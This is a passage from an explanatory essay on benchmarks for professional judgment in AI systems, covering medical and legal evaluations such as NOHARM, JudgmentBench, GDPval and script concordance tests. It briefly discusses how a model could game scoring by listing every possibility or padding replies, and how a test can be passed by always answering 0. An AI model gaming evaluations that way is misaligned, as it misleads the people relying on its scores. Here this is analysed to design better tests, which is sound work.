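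In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose is in two weeks, and she wants to continue. Her doctor asks only whether she can. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, involving her cancer specialist, referring her urgently to an allergist and telling her which symptoms should send her to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the risk of another reaction.

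A model makes an error of commission when it recommends something harmful, such as an unsafe infusion, and an error of omission when it leaves out something the patient needs, such as an urgent referral. Wu and colleagues wanted to count both, so they needed a list of everything a model might plausibly recommend.

Researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to protect patients' privacy. Specialists revised the recommendations or added missing information in 61% of cases. Eight language models then suggested good and bad actions for each case, and doctors helped reduce the suggestions to 4,249 distinct options. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every option on a version of the nine-point RAND/UCLA scale.

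At the extremes of the rating scale, leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors agree. In the scoring, severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate errors count 8 times as much as mild ones.

Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission could cause severe harm, two whose omission could cause moderate harm and four whose omission could cause mild harm. Their total weight is 24 + 16 + 4, or 44. A reply that includes all but the most important action covers six of the seven, or 86%, but its severity-weighted recall is only 20 out of 44, or 45%. A reply with only the most important action would have a recall of 55%. The weights therefore deal with the founder's problem more gradually than a pass-or-zero rule.

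Precision is the weighted share of a reply's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, among those that appear in the rubric. NOHARM combines it with recall in an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is precision and *R* is recall. The reply that missed the most important action but recommended nothing harmful has a precision of 100% and a recall of 45%, so its F1 score is 62.5%.

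Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 partly because nearby values produced similar rankings of models. The weights aren't meant to show that a severe error does exactly 24 times as much harm as a mild one. Language models do the marking, and they agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other (kappa of 0.804 against 0.784).

### How often advice could cause severe harm

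In the July 2026 version of the study, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. A doctor can look up a drug that a model recommends, but if the model leaves out a necessary blood test, its answer contains nothing for the doctor to check.

LiSA, a clinical search tool that bases its answers on medical sources, was at the safe end of the range, according to its maker AMBOSS in *Independent benchmark* (2026). Specialised tools of this kind generally did better than general-purpose models. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) reports that Doximity's tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Both companies are advertising good results, but researchers from Stanford and Harvard ran the test.

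Part of the specialised clinical tools' lead may come from their built-in instructions. General-purpose models did best when the prompt asked for a complete answer, while the clinical tools did not need that request. The scores without it are therefore more informative for testing what a system notices unprompted. The general-purpose models' improvement when asked also suggests that they otherwise leave out some things they could have mentioned.

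Wu and colleagues compared all the systems with a plan to do nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better. The comparison matters because a patient who cannot get specialist advice may get none at all, and even an imperfect model might then be an improvement. But the weakest system could still cause severe harm in 24.6% of cases, only about a third less often than doing nothing.

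These percentages are calculated as if a doctor followed the reply as a complete plan and added nothing, so they don't predict how many patients would come to harm. The marking is also strict, since an action the reply implies but doesn't state often counts as an omission. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, such as telling a patient when to come back, which a family doctor might do anyway.

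Good issue-spotting also requires ignoring what doesn't matter. For example, mentioning an old knee operation should not make a model's advice about a rash worse. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that altered the description but should not have altered the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, which produced 1,000 more versions. Models did worse even after slight changes, and the performance of weaker models fell by a larger proportion.

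NOHARM also gives some evidence that judgment needs its own tests. In an earlier analysis, scores on other benchmarks typically explained 62% of the variation in models' F1 scores and 53% of the variation in their severe-error rates. Among the better half of the models, the figures fell to 20% and 9%. Some of that drop is inevitable, because these models' scores are more alike, which leaves less variation to explain. Even so, a hospital choosing between two leading models would learn little about their safety from a general benchmark.

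### Asking another model, or helping a doctor

If models miss different things, one could check another's work. Maloo calculates that the eight leading models together passed 50.7% of KWBench's tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. But someone would have to know which model's answer to use on each task to get that result, and that person might be able to do the tasks without the models.

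Wu and colleagues tested combinations without assuming such knowledge. In some, a model revised its own answer, and in others a second model revised it or combined several answers. The gains depended on a strong model making the final revision, and adding models did not always help. Reviewing another model's work gave an F1 score 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review, which suggests that models miss partly different things.

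The researchers also studied whether AI helped doctors. Each of 101 qualified general physicians wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use the internet and medical references but no AI, for two they could also chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The researchers varied the order to reduce the effect of practice.

Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Some doctors in those conditions didn't use it, and those who did scored higher still. However, the doctors chose whether to use it, so those who did may have differed from the others in skill or in how hard they found a case.

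Doctors also frequently left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. The researchers found this by comparing the chat transcripts with the finished plans for 222 cases in which a doctor had used the model. Adding everything the model recommended would have raised the plans' scores above those of the model's own answers, because the doctors had caught some things that the model missed.

The doctors may sometimes have had good reasons for leaving something out. The study scored written plans rather than care, and a busy physician might not write down advice she gives every patient. But noticing a problem helps little if the person making the decision ignores the warning. On average, doctors sent the model only 1.8 messages per case, so most barely discussed with it what to include.

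### The problem with rewarding long lists

Scoring a system on recall alone rewards it for listing everything. A model could mention every disease that causes a headache and never miss the dangerous one, but its reply would be useless to a doctor with ten minutes per patient.

NOHARM discourages this by including precision in its score. Suppose the patient who needs seven actions gets a reply that recommends all seven, plus unsuitable actions with a total weight of 36. Recall is 100%, but precision is 44 out of 80, or 55%, and the F1 score is 71%. A reply with only the three most important actions would have 91% recall, 100% precision and an F1 score of 95%.

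A model can still pad its reply with harmless advice, because advice that matches nothing in the rubric does not reduce precision. Wu and colleagues therefore tried reducing recall for replies longer than the longest expert answer. The ranking of models hardly changed, which suggests that length does not explain why the top models ranked highest.

KWBench relies on its criteria to stop a model from passing by listing every possibility. In one example, a company is under attack from a short seller, an investor who profits if its share price falls, and the model must not recommend answering the accusations one by one. A model that listed that approach along with five other strategies would fail. Many criteria also require an explanation, so a reply can't pass by mentioning "possible signalling" in a list of twenty concerns.

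KWBench has less protection against false alarms. Maloo built so many of the tasks around hidden motives that a model would often be right if it flagged every buyer, lawyer and job candidate as hiding something. A few tasks are straightforward, but a better check would pair each suspicious case with an innocent one. For example, the same acquisition offer could come with a month to decide and no exclusivity, and a model would lose points for warning of a trap.

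Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* scores false alarms directly. It gives equal weight to patients with serious conditions and patients with harmless ones. A system loses 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 point for sending a harmless one for urgent care. A system that sends every patient for urgent care with the same heart attack warning misses no serious cases, but it scores zero.

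## Experts comparing two whole pieces of work

Rubrics and tests of omission both require someone to decide in advance what a good reply contains. In comparative judgment, a lawyer instead reads two complete replies to the founder's question and chooses the one she would rather send. She doesn't have to give a mark or explain her choice. Enough comparisons by enough lawyers produce a ranking of the replies.

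### From choices to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people judge more reliably when they compare two things than when they put a number on one. Most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier, but few can say what either weighs to the nearest kilogram. Something similar may apply to memos. A lawyer who gives a memo 7 out of 10 has to decide what a 7 means, and she may be stricter on Monday than on Friday. If she compares two memos, her strictness affects both equally.

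Counting wins gives a rough ranking, but it is unfair to a memo that happened to face strong opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by giving every piece of work a strength, θ. The probability that a lawyer prefers piece A to piece B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}$$

Suppose A's strength is ln 2, or about 0.69, and B's is 0. The exponentials are then 2 and 1, so A wins with probability 2/(2 + 1), or two times in three. In practice, analysts start with the lawyers' choices and look for the strengths that would make those choices most likely.

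The model can also rank pieces that nobody compared directly. If B beats a third piece, C, two times in three, the gap between A and C is 2 ln 2, and A should beat C four times in five.

Only the differences between strengths are meaningful. Adding 5 to every strength would leave every probability the same, so the scale has no pass mark, and the best piece could still be bad.

Like an average rating, the model can hide a split between experts. If half the lawyers prefer a cautious memo to a bold one two-thirds of the time, and the other half prefer the bold one just as often, the model gives the two memos equal strengths.

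### Comparison against rubrics

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had the same group of lawyers use both methods. Its 30 tasks and their rubrics came from BigLaw Bench, Harvey's private test. One task is to rewrite an indemnity clause in the client's favour, and another is to draft questions for a first interview with a client facing a lawsuit. The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the rest came through Snorkel AI, a data company.

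To find out which method is more accurate, researchers need a separate way of knowing which piece of work is better. Yang and colleagues deliberately varied the quality. For every task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 versions at each of three levels (excellent, good and intermediate) of depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. A good scoring method should rank the excellent versions highest and the intermediate ones lowest.

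Each lawyer alternated between the methods, using a rubric for about half of their tasks and comparison for the rest. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored one piece from each level. On a comparison task, the lawyer chose the better piece in each of the three possible pairs and could not call a tie.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all judgments on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
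| Share of single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would score about 0 on the first measure and 50% on the second. Comparison did better on both, but a reader who saw only the first row would think that rubrics are almost useless and lawyers' preferences almost perfect.

The first gap looks so large because that measure pools the lawyers' judgments before checking the order. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels in each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, that falls to about 64%, so a gap of 13 percentage points between individuals becomes one of 29 points between groups. Pooling has a similar effect on rubric scores, although they are averages rather than votes.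 The correlation widens the gap further, because with only three levels, swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

The pooled result is useful for a benchmark that has 17 lawyers compare each pair, while the second row is more useful for a partner choosing between two drafts on her own. It suggests that she would pick the intended draft about two times in three.

Adding more lawyers might not have fixed the rubrics, because the average score would only get closer to whatever the rubric rewards. When Yang and colleagues compared pieces from different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, two memos might both earn the point for mentioning a deadline, even if only one explained what would happen if the client missed it.

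The lawyers' preferences also varied considerably. Yang and colleagues found that 66.2% of choices matched the majority choice of the other lawyers who had compared the same two levels on the same task. Any two lawyers agreed just 55.3% of the time, about what you would expect if each independently favoured the higher level two times in three. But the lawyers usually saw different versions of the work, so they were not always disagreeing about the same text.

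### How much of the preference was for length

In JudgmentBench, the excellent version of a piece was typically twice as long as the intermediate one. Someone who always picked the longer piece would have chosen the better one 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did.

The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. They kept the excellent piece in each pair but replaced the weaker piece with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. For example, if the excellent piece had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version of the weaker piece would have about 3,000. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent piece 70.3% of the time, but after the change they chose it 43.7% of the time.

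Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of length by assuming that the excellent piece had gained as much from being longer as it now lost from being shorter, and that nothing else had changed. On those assumptions, the lawyers would choose the excellent piece 57.0% of the time if the two pieces were equally long, the midpoint of the two results. Length would then account for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance, or about two-thirds. That share is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

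This doesn't prove the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and tripling the length of the weaker piece may have improved it. Still, 57.0% is only 2.8 points above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody adjusted the rubric scores for length, so we can't tell from them which method would do better at equal length. But the advantage of comparison is probably smaller than either headline measure suggests.

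Length also makes it hard to interpret the results for LLM judges. All eight that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended order better by comparing two pieces of work than by using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level piece 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. It may judge legal work better than the lawyers or favour length more strongly.

Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience picked the higher level 55.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any experience group. They may have been looking for qualities, such as brevity, that the instructions to Claude had not produced.

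*SoK* (2026), the survey of legal grading that covers the Polish procurement exam, also objects that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real answers differ in which issues they deal with, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers either. Yang and colleagues tried pieces that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, and comparison kept a similar advantage. But the judge in that experiment was GPT-5.4, so the result does not show how lawyers would have judged the pieces.

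This objection is probably the most serious one for issue-spotting. Suppose one memo about the founder's contract is elegant and the other is clumsy, but only the clumsy one warns her about her house. A test of judgment needs to measure how often lawyers would choose the clumsy memo, and JudgmentBench was not built to include pairs like that.

### AI work against a professional's

Comparison also lets researchers evaluate AI work against a professional's without writing an answer key. To keep the comparison fair, the judges shouldn't know which is which. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which lawyers and law students rated the correctness of documents labelled as human or AI work. In 75 side-by-side comparisons, they preferred the document labelled as human 35 times and the one labelled as AI 7 times, with no preference in the other 33. The labels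 influenced the lawyers less than the students, but the lawyers still preferred the documents labelled as human, by 14 to 5.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. The tasks are based on professionals' own work and take an expert about seven hours on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and its files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by AI models and by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts wrote down their reasons.

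The blinding was imperfect because an expert who recognised the models' writing habits could have guessed which work came from a machine. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, if a tie counts as half an agreement with a win or a loss. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The grader was less reliable on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because language models often favour their own responses.

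Experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, to be as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures count ties as successes, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100%.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares newer models on the same tasks, but only with each other, so its ratings do not measure how often a model would match a professional. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, which express the Bradley-Terry idea in different units. On the standard Elo scale, a gap of ln 2 is about 120 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A 10-point lead predicts winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating has a margin of error of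 about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. An earlier version of the benchmark used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge instead of human experts, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

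In late 2025, the best AI systems matched professionals in almost half of GDPval's comparisons but on hardly any of the freelance projects. A figure for how often AI matches professionals therefore means little without a description of the work. Such figures also go out of date quickly. The one for freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

A win rate also counts every loss equally, though losses can differ greatly in seriousness. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were catastrophic, which includes a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was the better of the two.

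GDPval does little to test issue-spotting, because its requests are detailed. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter requests, which are probably closer to a busy client's email. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these and struggled to work out the missing context.

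### Law professors judging their peers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used questions that leave more room for judgment. The researchers recruited 16 professors who taught contract law from the same textbook at 14 US law schools. The professors wrote questions that students typically ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Some were about what a case had decided, while others were about how the law would apply to new facts or whether a legal rule was good policy.

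Each professor answered some of the questions, and so did the AI systems Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the textbook. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They could also flag an answer as harmful to learning.

The AI answers won 75.33% of the comparisons with professors' answers. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. Gemini won 77.17% of comparisons on questions about cases or statutes and 74.24% on hypothetical questions, so its advantage was only slightly smaller when the questions required more reasoning. The professors flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

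The results depended heavily on which professor the AI systems were compared with. One professor won about 3% of comparisons with the AI systems, and another won about 51%. The share of answers flagged for harm also varied widely, from 1% for one professor to almost 40% for another. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product beats law professors, but a law school would want to know which professors were in the comparison.

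The study also shows why the Bradley-Terry model can give a different order from simple win rates. NotebookLM tied with one professor and beat all the others, but it won only about 40% of its comparisons with Gemini. When Salinas and colleagues fitted the model to all the choices together, Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

Longer answers again tended to win, but the AI answers won more often than the researchers predicted from features such as length, structure, readability and confident tone. Professors agreed with each other most on policy questions, which have no single right answer, at about 77%. A general preference for AI answers would have produced less agreement, so the professors seem to have shared some standard of quality.

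Only 16 of the 60 professors the researchers could have recruited took part. The comparisons used short, one-off answers, so they did not test what a professor can do in office hours, such as asking what confused the student, noticing that she also misunderstood last week's case, and starting there. The study also did not measure what students learned.

Both AI systems date from 2025. To include newer ones, Salinas and colleagues used another model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge. They had first found that it matched the professors' majority choices about as well as the most typical professor did. Llama-4 Maverick ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and placed every AI system above the average professor.

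### A ranking for each lawyer

LegalBench2's preference rankings cover areas including contracts, litigation, arbitration and legal aid. Guha wants to use these rankings to build and check LLM judges, which read a task and two responses and predict which response an expert lawyer would prefer.

The project's page, LegalBench V2, illustrates this with two summaries of a court decision, written for a litigator who needs to know what the court held and how far its reasoning extends. One is accurate but starts with two paragraphs of procedural history and leaves out the limits the court placed on its ruling. The other starts with the holding and points out the fact that may keep the ruling from applying to later cases. The project also asks lawyers to contribute pairs of human-written responses that reflect different levels of experience or different approaches. Such pairs would avoid JudgmentBench's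 reliance on a model told to write less well.

Guha also proposes a separate leaderboard for each lawyer. This would help with the cautious and bold memos that the Bradley-Terry model scored as equal. If the model were fitted to each lawyer's choices separately, the cautious memo would score ln 2 higher than the bold one for half of the lawyers and ln 2 lower for the other half.

Guha describes these personal leaderboards as a research problem and does not report results for them. One difficulty is the number of comparisons. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so comparing every pair on 30 tasks would take 5,700 choices, or about 180 hours of one lawyer's time at JudgmentBench's median of 1.9 minutes per choice. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model requires far fewer pairs, and an LLM judge could learn the lawyer's preferences and make the remaining choices, though it would also learn any habit the lawyer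 has of choosing the longer memo.

### What a choice leaves out

The best argument for comparison is that experts can reward qualities that nobody thought to list. A rubric gave no points to the reply that warned the founder her customer was about to go bankrupt, but a lawyer comparing that reply with an ordinary one could still prefer it.

The drawback is that experts can choose without giving a reason. If lawyers prefer one system's memos 70% of the time, its rival's developer does not know what to fix, and a client cannot tell whether the losing memos were dull or wrong. Written explanations help: Patwardhan and colleagues learned from those in GDPval that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, and GPT-5 because of its formatting. But writing explanations takes time, which reduces one of the method's main advantages over rubrics.

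Experts comparing whole pieces of work also reward polish. In the original GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and slide layouts and GPT-5 for its accuracy, and Claude came first overall. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, mostly for layout problems, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Presentation is part of professional work, and a client may never find a warning buried in a badly organised memo, but anyone measuring judgment needs to separate it from presentation. AA-Briefcase does this by having judges compare analysis and presentation separately, and Artificial Analysis (2026) combines both ratings with a rubric score.

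The biggest weakness of comparison for issue-spotting is that it cannot reveal a problem both pieces missed. If neither memo mentions the founder's house, the lawyer comparing them must still choose one, and the result won't show that both were dangerous. She might notice the omission if she read the whole contract, but a quick comparison gives her little reason to do so. Yang and colleagues told their lawyers that they could skim or search reference documents, some of which were more than 100 pages long.

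Adding a professional's work to the comparison helps only if the professional caught the problem and the judge recognises its importance. A rubric can be a more dependable check. *SoK* cites a study of US exams in which an LLM judge that used the rubric to compare answers did as well as one that scored each answer separately. A firm could also combine the two methods, first rejecting every reply that fails to warn the founder about her house, then asking its lawyers to choose among the rest.

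## Scoring by agreement with a panel of experts

Researchers can also give the test to a group of experienced professionals, then award later test-takers points for answering as the group did. With this method, nobody has to write a rubric or read two long memos. In 2000, Bernard Charlin and his colleagues described the best-known test of this kind, the script concordance test. Medical schools use it to examine how students reason when the right answer is unclear.

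### How a script concordance test works

In the theory behind the test, a script is a doctor's organised knowledge of who tends to get an illness, what it looks like and what to do about it. Experienced doctors are thought to check each new fact about a patient against the scripts they already have in mind. The test covers one small step in that process, judging whether a new fact makes a diagnosis more or less likely.

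*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives an example question. A 63-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with weakness on her left side. The examinee imagines suspecting a brain abscess and then learning that she had dental work a month ago. They answer on a scale from −2 (an abscess is now ruled out or almost ruled out) to +2 (it is certain or almost certain), where 0 means the dental work makes no difference. Another question about the same woman pairs a possible stroke with her use of an oestrogen cream.

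Suppose ten doctors answer the abscess question. Six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. The credit for each answer is the number of panellists who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer:

| Answer | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

An examinee's final score is their average credit across all the questions, multiplied by 100.

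Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, report that questions on which the panel disagrees somewhat, like this one, separate experienced from inexperienced examinees better than questions on which the panel is unanimous. They treat very wide disagreement as noise.

An expert would not normally score 100 on such a test. If another doctor's answers followed the same 6–3–1 split, their expected credit on the abscess question would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77. Hardly any doctor on the panel would get full marks, but a system that always chose the most popular answer would. The highest scores therefore go to systems that predict the majority, and a model's score is hard to interpret without the scores of real doctors on the same questions.

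There is good evidence that students earn their points by reasoning correctly. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) had 209 medical students write their reasons before choosing each answer. The reasons matched the experts' for 1,673 of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit. However, only one of the researchers compared the reasons. The team had also already fixed or removed questions that split the panel badly, so tests that still contain such questions might do less well.

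The written reasons also revealed a faulty question. It described a man who had stomach pain for three days that antacids relieved. The panel thought this made an endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach, much less appropriate. Many students assumed the pain kept coming back and answered that an endoscopy was more appropriate. They got no credit, although their answer was reasonable under that assumption.

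Even a well-written question tests only part of professional judgment, because it gives the examinee the important fact. A doctor in an emergency department would have to think to ask the woman about her teeth.

### How language models have scored

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues turned these tests into a benchmark for AI. Its 750 questions come from ten sets that cover several specialties and countries, and nine of the sets were previously unreleased. For comparison, the researchers had answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished their training.

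The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reported the first results in early 2025. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or outperformed students on several of the tests but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. Surprisingly, o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored lower than GPT-4o.

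Later that year, the journal NEJM AI published a larger version that tested ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o (63.9%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%). o3 also reasons at length, so such reasoning doesn't always lower the score. But the models fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

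McCoy and colleagues also found that the models chose −2 and +2 too often, especially those trained to reason, and often failed to choose 0 when a new fact should have made no difference. ICT&health's *Study* (2025), a news report on the research, explains that the models tended to find reasons why irrelevant facts mattered instead of dismissing them. For example, a model might argue that the woman's oestrogen cream was linked to a stroke even if the panel thought the cream was irrelevant. A system that did this would also raise false alarms when reviewing a contract.

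Some of the apparent overconfidence could come from how a model reads the scale. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a clot in the lung, then notices a swollen leg, a sign six times as common in patients with a clot as in those without. The odds rise from 1 in 4 to 6 in 4, so the probability rises to 60%. On the scale Wan and colleagues used, +2 means "much more likely", which fits. On the scale in Lubarsky and colleagues' example, +2 means certain or almost certain, so +1 would be better. A model could judge the patient correctly and still lose half the credit by reading the labels differently from the panel. This would not explain why models treat irrelevant facts as important, which is the more worrying result.

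*ER-Reason* (2025), a later test by Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, used real emergency-department notes. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases in which test results and other findings arrive one at a time. After each finding, the model rates how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis and ranks all the possible diagnoses. Fournier and colleagues had advised against building up a case this way, because one mistake can affect several later answers. Mehandru and colleagues chose it because doctors work this way, and they did find that models' accuracy fell as the evidence accumulated.

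Two physicians scored each step separately, and a third settled their disagreements. This panel was too small for the usual partial credit, so the researchers used a weighted version of kappa, which penalises an answer according to its distance from the physicians' answer. Choosing +1 when the physicians chose +2 is penalised a quarter as much as choosing −2.

In the May 2026 version of the study, o4-mini had the highest kappa, 0.691. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 without extended reasoning and 0.676 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse when it reasoned at length. The physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. But their final rankings of the diagnoses correlated at 0.766, while no model's rankings correlated with the agreed answer at more than 0.634. Newer models may have closed this gap.

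The researchers then gave the models the physicians' written reasons. With the reasons for every step so far, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning put the right diagnosis first in 88.1% of cases, up from 70.1%. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models had much of the knowledge they needed but struggled to organise it. They also acknowledge that the reasons could have given away part of the answer. In one example, a physician wrote that a lung clot was the least likely diagnosis.

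Panels can also provide a standard for treatment decisions. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, published in September 2026, compared models' choices with those of the St. Gallen panel, a group of breast-cancer experts. The models' first choices matched the panel's in 54 to 64% of cases, and one of their top two choices matched in 77 to 89%, excluding yes-or-no questions. Whether 60% is poor depends on how divided the experts were. If they had split 60–40 on every question, an expert picked at random would also have matched the majority 60% of the time.

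### Scoring well without reasoning

Matthew Lineberry and colleagues found a serious weakness in script concordance tests. They reanalysed an earlier test and calculated that someone who answered 0 to every question would outscore most of the real examinees. The panel had only eight members, so the result might have been a fluke. Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the check on three tests with panels of at least 15:

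| Test | Always answering 0 | Random answers | Real examinees' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 52.2 | 35.8 | 59.3 |
| Neurology | 53.2 | 35.9 | 67.9 |
| General surgery | 51.7 | 42.6 | 68.1 |

The average for radiation oncology includes residents. The medical students who took that test averaged 51.6, slightly less than they would have scored by answering 0 to every question without reading it. Always answering 0 scores this well because 0 was the panel's most popular answer to about a quarter of the questions and earns partial credit on many others. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that any real examinee had tried this.

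Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 52.1% is about what a constant answer of 0 scored on all three tests. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but anyone publishing a model's score should also publish what a constant 0 would have scored on the same questions. The weighted kappa in *ER-Reason* already includes this check, because it would be zero for a model that always gave the same answer.

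Lineberry and colleagues also objected to the panel. Wan and colleagues recount that the panel's most popular answer can change over time in complex and controversial cases. An examinee also gets partial credit for making the same mistake as a few of the panellists.

Small panels make the credits less stable. If one of the six doctors who chose +1 had chosen 0 instead, the split would be 5–3–2, and the credit for 0 would rise from 0.17 to 0.40. On a panel of twenty with the same original proportions, one such change would raise it only to 0.27. Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 members for high-stakes exams and report little improvement beyond 20. Reliability is much lower with fewer than ten. The usual scoring also gives every panellist an equal vote, regardless of accuracy.

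Who sits on the panel also matters, as Peyrony and colleagues found when they scored the same students against different panels. Fournier and colleagues prefer doctors with broad experience of the field to specialists in a narrow part of it.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, but most have drawbacks. Lubarsky and colleagues removed questions whose most popular answer was 0 from the radiation-oncology test, one at a time. Once these made up less than 7% of the test, answering 0 to every question scored 34.4, more than two standard deviations below the real examinees' average, a common threshold for failing. However, those are the questions that test whether someone can recognise an irrelevant fact, which the language models did badly, so a test with few of them would hide one of the models' main faults.

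Another group countered a related trick, avoiding −2 and +2, by making an extreme answer the panel's most common one on half the questions. Replacing the five-point scale with a three-point scale would be simpler, but it raises the score from guessing. On the radiation-oncology test, random answers scored 43.7 on a three-point scale and 35.8 on the original five-point scale.

Asking for reasons, as Wan and colleagues did, has fewer drawbacks. It could reveal when a model gives the panel's number for a bad reason. However, someone has to read the reasons, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

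Panels are also hard to recruit. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes a test in which ChatGPT-4o wrote 32 questions for 25 medical students and six language models replaced the expert panel. A panel of models might be good enough for practice, but it would be a poor way to test another model, which could score points for sharing the panel's overconfidence.

### Choosing the best and worst response

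Situational judgment tests use expert agreement for a different kind of question, in which the examinee reads about a dilemma at work and either picks the best and worst of several responses or ranks them. Experts usually supply the answer key. *Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain uses such a test to shortlist doctors for specialist training in fields such as general practice and psychiatry.

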